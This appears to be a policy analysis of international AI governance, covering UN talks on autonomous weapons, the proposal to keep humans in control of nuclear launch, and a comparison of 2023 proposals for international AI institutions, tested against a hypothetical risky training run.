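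Pressure grew before the review conference. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted for another UN resolution on 29 October 2026. Seven countries wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

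The 128 parties to the convention could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. On 21 November they agreed instead to begin developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

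This is progress, since the experts now have a text to write. But governments also replaced one deadline with another, whereas under the Board's plan the issue would have gone to the Assembly. The 98 governments that want a binding agreement are just over half of the UN's members, so they might have the votes to start negotiations there.

Whether governments should move the talks on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly depends on how useful a treaty would be without the main military powers. In the 1990s, governments frustrated with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for the current talks, negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but many other countries destroyed their stocks and the trade in these mines shrank. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because the countries most likely to stay out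 are also among those developing the most advanced systems. The Board presented the Assembly as a way to re-energise the talks. But the threat of moving there will put pressure on the governments blocking progress in Geneva only if they would mind a treaty that they could decline to sign.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The Board's last AI proposal was its most cautiously worded. The Board thought that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force, above all with nuclear weapons, but it asked governments only to "consider" banning any launch from a nuclear weapons "platform" that was not under human control. "Platform" presumably means whatever carries or fires the weapon, such as a submarine, a bomber or a missile silo.

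A ban on automatic launch would leave much of the danger in place, because the Board's wording covers the launch itself but not the warning or advice before it. Suppose that an AI system analyses satellite data, reports with 97 per cent confidence that missiles are on their way and recommends a response, and a president has six minutes to decide. The president still controls the launch but has little to go on except the system's report.

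The United States, Britain and France had already promised more than this in 2022, when they jointly undertook to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Board referred to existing commitments by some member states, but its endnote cites only Britain's defence AI strategy and a news report on Guterres's call for action on autonomous weapons. The Board did not discuss how to verify a ban, which would be very difficult because states keep the software in their nuclear command systems secret.

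Other governments were slow to join. The United States put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it from the version it opened to other countries that November. The biggest step came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what the Board had asked for, and it included China, which had not joined the 2022 commitment. But it was still a political statement by two of the nine nuclear-armed states, with no way to verify compliance.

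In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution covers more than the ban the Board proposed, because it includes the systems that warn and advise leaders. But the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it. A global ban without them would mostly bind countries that have no nuclear weapons.

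The remaining option is direct talks between the nuclear powers. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) advised Washington and Beijing to keep their planned AI dialogue modest, with officials and technical experts exchanging good practice on problems such as unreliable systems and weapons-related misuse rather than attempting an arms-control deal. It noted that a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled. On this view, a ban of the kind the Board proposed would be too ambitious for now. But a government that has no intention of automating nuclear launch gives up very little by promising to keep a human in charge of it, so that promise may be one of the easier commitments to put in writing.

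Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. This would cover far more than nuclear launch, but no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither account specifies who must approve a nuclear launch or what that person must know first.

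## How the proposals compare with other calls of 2023 for international AI institutions

The Board mentioned an international AI agency only once, in endnote 197, where it wrote that a student at United World College South East Asia, a school in Singapore, had proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that could "eventually" oversee and monitor the development of AI norms. The Board did not say whether it agreed. It attached the note to a sentence about scientific advisers reporting to the proposed Digitalization Commission, and referred readers to a website for the main ideas from its consultations.

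The Board printed the student's name as Jason Housenloy. He is almost certainly Jason Hausenloy, who five months after the Board reported co-wrote a paper on AI for the United Nations University, which had served as the Board's secretariat. The university describes him as a researcher based in Singapore whose subjects include "the potential creation of an International Agency on AI". The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, still introduced him as a high-school student when it made him a fellow in 2024. Neither organisation names his school, but his city, age and subject all fit the student the Board named.

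Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, had already sketched an agency with the same name in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?*. Still, the proposal by Hausenloy, a student, reached the Board before OpenAI or Guterres had called for anything similar. He soon moved on from it, and by October 2023 he had co-written a paper arguing that an international AI organisation was premature and another proposing the strictest regime of the year.

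### The rival designs

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an international authority over every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers released their models. It would deal with existential risk, while individual countries would decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. Guterres told reporters in June that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

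Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, started from the jobs that needed doing. The eleven researchers, some of them at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divided these jobs among four possible bodies and named the main weakness of each:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate. It would have little research to draw on, and governments might politicise it.
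- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its standards could quickly go out of date, and states might not join.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. But the same systems could also help people do harm.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together as CERN, the European physics laboratory, does. It might not get access to the best models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies building them.

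Robert Trager, one of the eleven, led a separate proposal in August for an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Its model was civil aviation, where an international body audits how well each state oversees its airlines. A certified country would regulate its own developers to an agreed standard. Other members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal covered only civilian AI.

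The technology investor Ian Hogarth had suggested something more drastic in the *Financial Times* in April, a few days before the Board reported. In his thought experiment, "the Island", researchers would build the most powerful AI in one highly secure facility, and governments would outlaw every other attempt. Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis turned this into a proposal in October. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. Companies could still make narrower systems.

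Other groups asked for much less. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) proposed a Global AI Observatory, which they considered necessary before any serious regulation. It would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems. The Board cited an essay by Geoff Mulgan on global governance, and Adam Day, who co-led its secretariat, later discussed the observatory in a book. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a scientific panel on AI safety. Its seven signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

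Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, counted forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven categories: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, joint research, and distributing benefits or access. The Board's plan belongs in the two consensus-building categories, with a little coordination of standards, while OpenAI's plan belongs under enforcement.

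The Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres formed in October 2023, could consider all of these proposals. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), and they served in a personal capacity. Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, noted that the group would have little power but could shape a future UN agency. In its interim report that December, the body listed seven functions for international governance, from regular scientific assessment to holding states to agreed norms, but deferred the question of which institutions should perform them. It did not rule out binding rules and enforcement.

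The Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024. Besides a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, it recommended an exchange for AI standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for AI data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The data framework linked data and AI, a connection the Board had missed. The members did not yet recommend an international AI agency, but they wrote that if the risks became more serious, governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce. The report reflected a majority view, and no member had to endorse every point.

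The OECD says these recommendations inspired governments when they adopted the Global Digital Compact. But the final report appeared only three days before the summit, when the compact was nearly finished, so any influence must have come mostly through the interim report and the members' contacts with diplomats.

| Proposal | Function | Whom it binds | Enforcement | Risks addressed | Place of poorer countries |
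|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Board, April 2023 | Scientific and political consensus, common standards | Nobody | None | Existential risk, military misuse, fragmented rules | A voice in the dialogues |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Enforcing standards | Developers above a threshold | Inspections, audits, limits on release | Existential risk | No specific role |
| Ho and colleagues, July 2023 | Consensus, standards, access and joint research, in four bodies | States that join, and developers through them | Possible monitoring | Misuse, accidents, unequal access | Access to advanced AI |
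| Trager and colleagues, August 2023 | Coordinating and enforcing regulation | Governments, which regulate their own companies | Loss of trade in chips and AI products | Harm from civilian AI, including threats to public safety | May seek certification, and risk losing trade without it |
| Exclusive laboratory, April and October 2023 | Joint research, enforcing a ban | Every other developer of advanced AI | A ban, with the details left open | Existential risk | A share of the benefits for members |
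| Advisory Body on AI, 2023–24 | Consensus, coordination, distributing benefits | Nobody for now | None for now | A wide range, including misuse and inequality | A fund, training and a voice in the dialogue |

### One training run under each design

Suppose a company plans to start training a new model in six weeks. Scientists abroad expect the model to help amateurs design dangerous pathogens, but the company's own government disagrees and wants the training to go ahead.

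Under the Board's plan, worried governments could raise the matter at the next dialogue, and the company could attend if it wished. Scientific advisers could discuss the danger in their next report. If the dialogues had already produced a relevant standard, critics could point out that the company was ignoring it. But nobody could demand to see the training plan, and the company would start on schedule. The outcome would be much the same under the institutions the Advisory Body recommended, though they might publish a better account of the danger.

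OpenAI's proposed agency could send inspectors to a project if it was above the threshold and its home government had joined. The inspectors could require tests and limit the model's release. The IAEA has less power. When it finds that a state has broken its obligations, its board can report the state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. An AI agency that worked the same way could do little about an American or Chinese company that had its government's support.

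The threshold would also need constant revision. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a 2023 model would cost about a thirtieth as much by 2026. An agency would have to either lower its threshold and inspect far more projects, or miss more and more models as capable as those it used to inspect.

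The four bodies that Ho and colleagues describe would give the worried governments more options. The commission could judge whether their fear was reasonable, and the safety project could study the model if the company let it. The collaborative might even offer the home country access to a safer system in return for stopping, since Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that sharing AI could reward states for accepting rules. But the governance organization could check on the company only if governments had given it that job, which the proposal treats as a possibility for later.

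Under Trager's plan, the other members could withdraw the country's certificate, stop buying products made with its AI and stop selling it chips. A mid-sized country that imports all its advanced chips would probably give way. The United States would be harder to pressure, because American companies design most of those chips and many of the products. Withdrawing a certificate could also take longer than six weeks, so the plan is better suited to deterring violations than to stopping them quickly.

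With an exclusive laboratory, if the company's government had signed up, the company would be breaking the law as soon as it began. This is the only design in which nobody would have to prove that the particular model was dangerous. If the government had not joined, the members would still have to choose between persuasion, sanctions and force. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not address how to enforce the ban or whether governments would agree to it.

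In most of these versions, the company's home government matters more than the design of the international body. If the government shared the scientists' fears, it could stop the company under its own laws, and an international body would mainly help it understand the danger. The body would make the most difference if the government was undecided, or would restrain its companies only if rival countries did the same.

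### Norms or inspectors

Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, made the fullest case against creating an agency in the near term. Foundation models are trained on very large datasets and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper compared four institutions and concluded that the UN could copy none of them. The IAEA relies on clear standards, and AI had none. CERN is a joint scientific project and governs nobody. The International Civil Aviation Organization takes about two years to adopt a standard. It also deals mostly with aircraft that already exist, whereas an AI model can become dangerous during development. The IPCC seemed the best starting point and was cheap, at about $6 million a year, but governments can ignore it.

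Hausenloy and Dennis thought the IAEA too slow because its coordinated research projects take a year or two to produce results. But those projects are separate from its inspections, which would be the part worth copying. They also objected that the IAEA deals with states, while private companies build AI. But private companies also run nuclear plants, and IAEA inspectors visit them because the host state has agreed to it.

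The lack of a standard is a harder problem. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records. An AI evaluator tries to elicit a model's abilities, and failing to find a dangerous one does not prove the model lacks it. In 2023, Hausenloy and Dennis counted only a few dozen leading experts doing this work. More people do it now, but adding staff would not remove this uncertainty.

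Hausenloy and Dennis advised the UN to build norms and consensus, and to give weaker countries a voice. They wanted the Advisory Body to hold consultations around the world on how much risk was acceptable, and to draft a Universal Declaration on AI in time for the Summit of the Future. Governments did not adopt such a declaration. Hausenloy and Dennis also wanted the UN to draft model laws so that countries could punish reckless companies in similar ways, with fines, bans on illegal services and, for repeat offenders, limits on buying computing hardware.

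So they accepted the need for force but wanted national governments to apply it. They wrote that "only binding oversight" could coordinate responsible progress, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. In the imaginary case, their approach would let worried governments jointly close their markets to the company, but it would not help them find out what the company was training.

Hausenloy and Dennis had also written in September that an institution which assumed a common scientific purpose "seems unrealistic", since companies were racing each other for profit. In October, with Miotti, they proposed such an institution. The two papers are compatible if the first describes what the UN could do soon and the second describes a long-term goal, but the October paper does not explain how to get from one to the other.

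Nabil (2023), of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, addressed to Guterres's technology envoy, Nabil noted that people calling for an agency wanted different things. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had in mind something like CERN, and Altman something like the IAEA. Nabil thought the UN should give the work to its existing bodies, because autonomous weapons, surveillance and poor countries' access to AI are separate problems that need separate expertise. Nabil also thought the UN could advise governments that lack specialists and develop voluntary frameworks, and expected it to make more progress on civilian AI than on military AI. Governments later chose to focus on civilian AI.

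This works well for many uses of AI. A UN human rights office knows more about police surveillance than a new agency would. But a general-purpose model still in training does not yet belong to any of these fields. If it later helped someone make a pathogen, the obvious forum would be the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors of its own.

Nabil also argued that an IAEA model fits AI badly because AI is easier to develop than nuclear technology and far more people can do it. That is true of most AI, but supporters of such an agency were thinking of the few projects at the frontier. Hausenloy and Dennis put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and noted that only a few countries make the specialised chips. Inspectors might find such a project by tracking the hardware, but they would have much more trouble finding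 copies of the finished model once someone had released or stolen it, because anyone can copy the files.

Defenders of an agency answer that norms without inspection do not restrain developers. Even a government that wants its companies to be careful will hesitate to hold them back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Inspections can catch violations and also reassure governments that their rivals are complying. Ho and colleagues, however, expected monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, though they thought those powers might share an interest in safety.

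This seems to me the best argument for an agency, and it applies mainly to the United States and China.

Despite their doubts about an agency, Hausenloy and Dennis also wanted the UN to begin with those two countries, because those countries had the most power to reduce the risk.

### The agency idea in 2026

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, calls China the first major power to formally propose a dedicated AI institution, and uses the IAEA as a precedent for creating one. But Li's proposal was mainly about cooperation and sharing AI with developing countries. In Maas and Villalobos's categories, it is closer to an institution that distributes benefits than to one that enforces restrictions, and it would not obviously give foreign inspectors access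 to Chinese or American data centres.

Academics continue to propose stronger bodies. Bayer (2025) argued for an International AI Governance Organisation explicitly aimed at preventing catastrophe from highly capable or autonomous AI. Governments have shown less interest, and the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue have no power to inspect companies. Maas and Villalobos warned in 2023 that states increasingly prefer to extend existing rules and institutions, and that the United States was moving towards non-binding agreements.

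The Advisory Body left open the possibility of an agency if the risks grew, but it set no test for when they would justify one and did not say who would decide. The UN's scientific panel could report that the danger had increased, as it began to do in July 2026, but governments would still have to agree that the increase was large enough to justify an agency. The countries with the most advanced AI companies would have the most to lose by agreeing.
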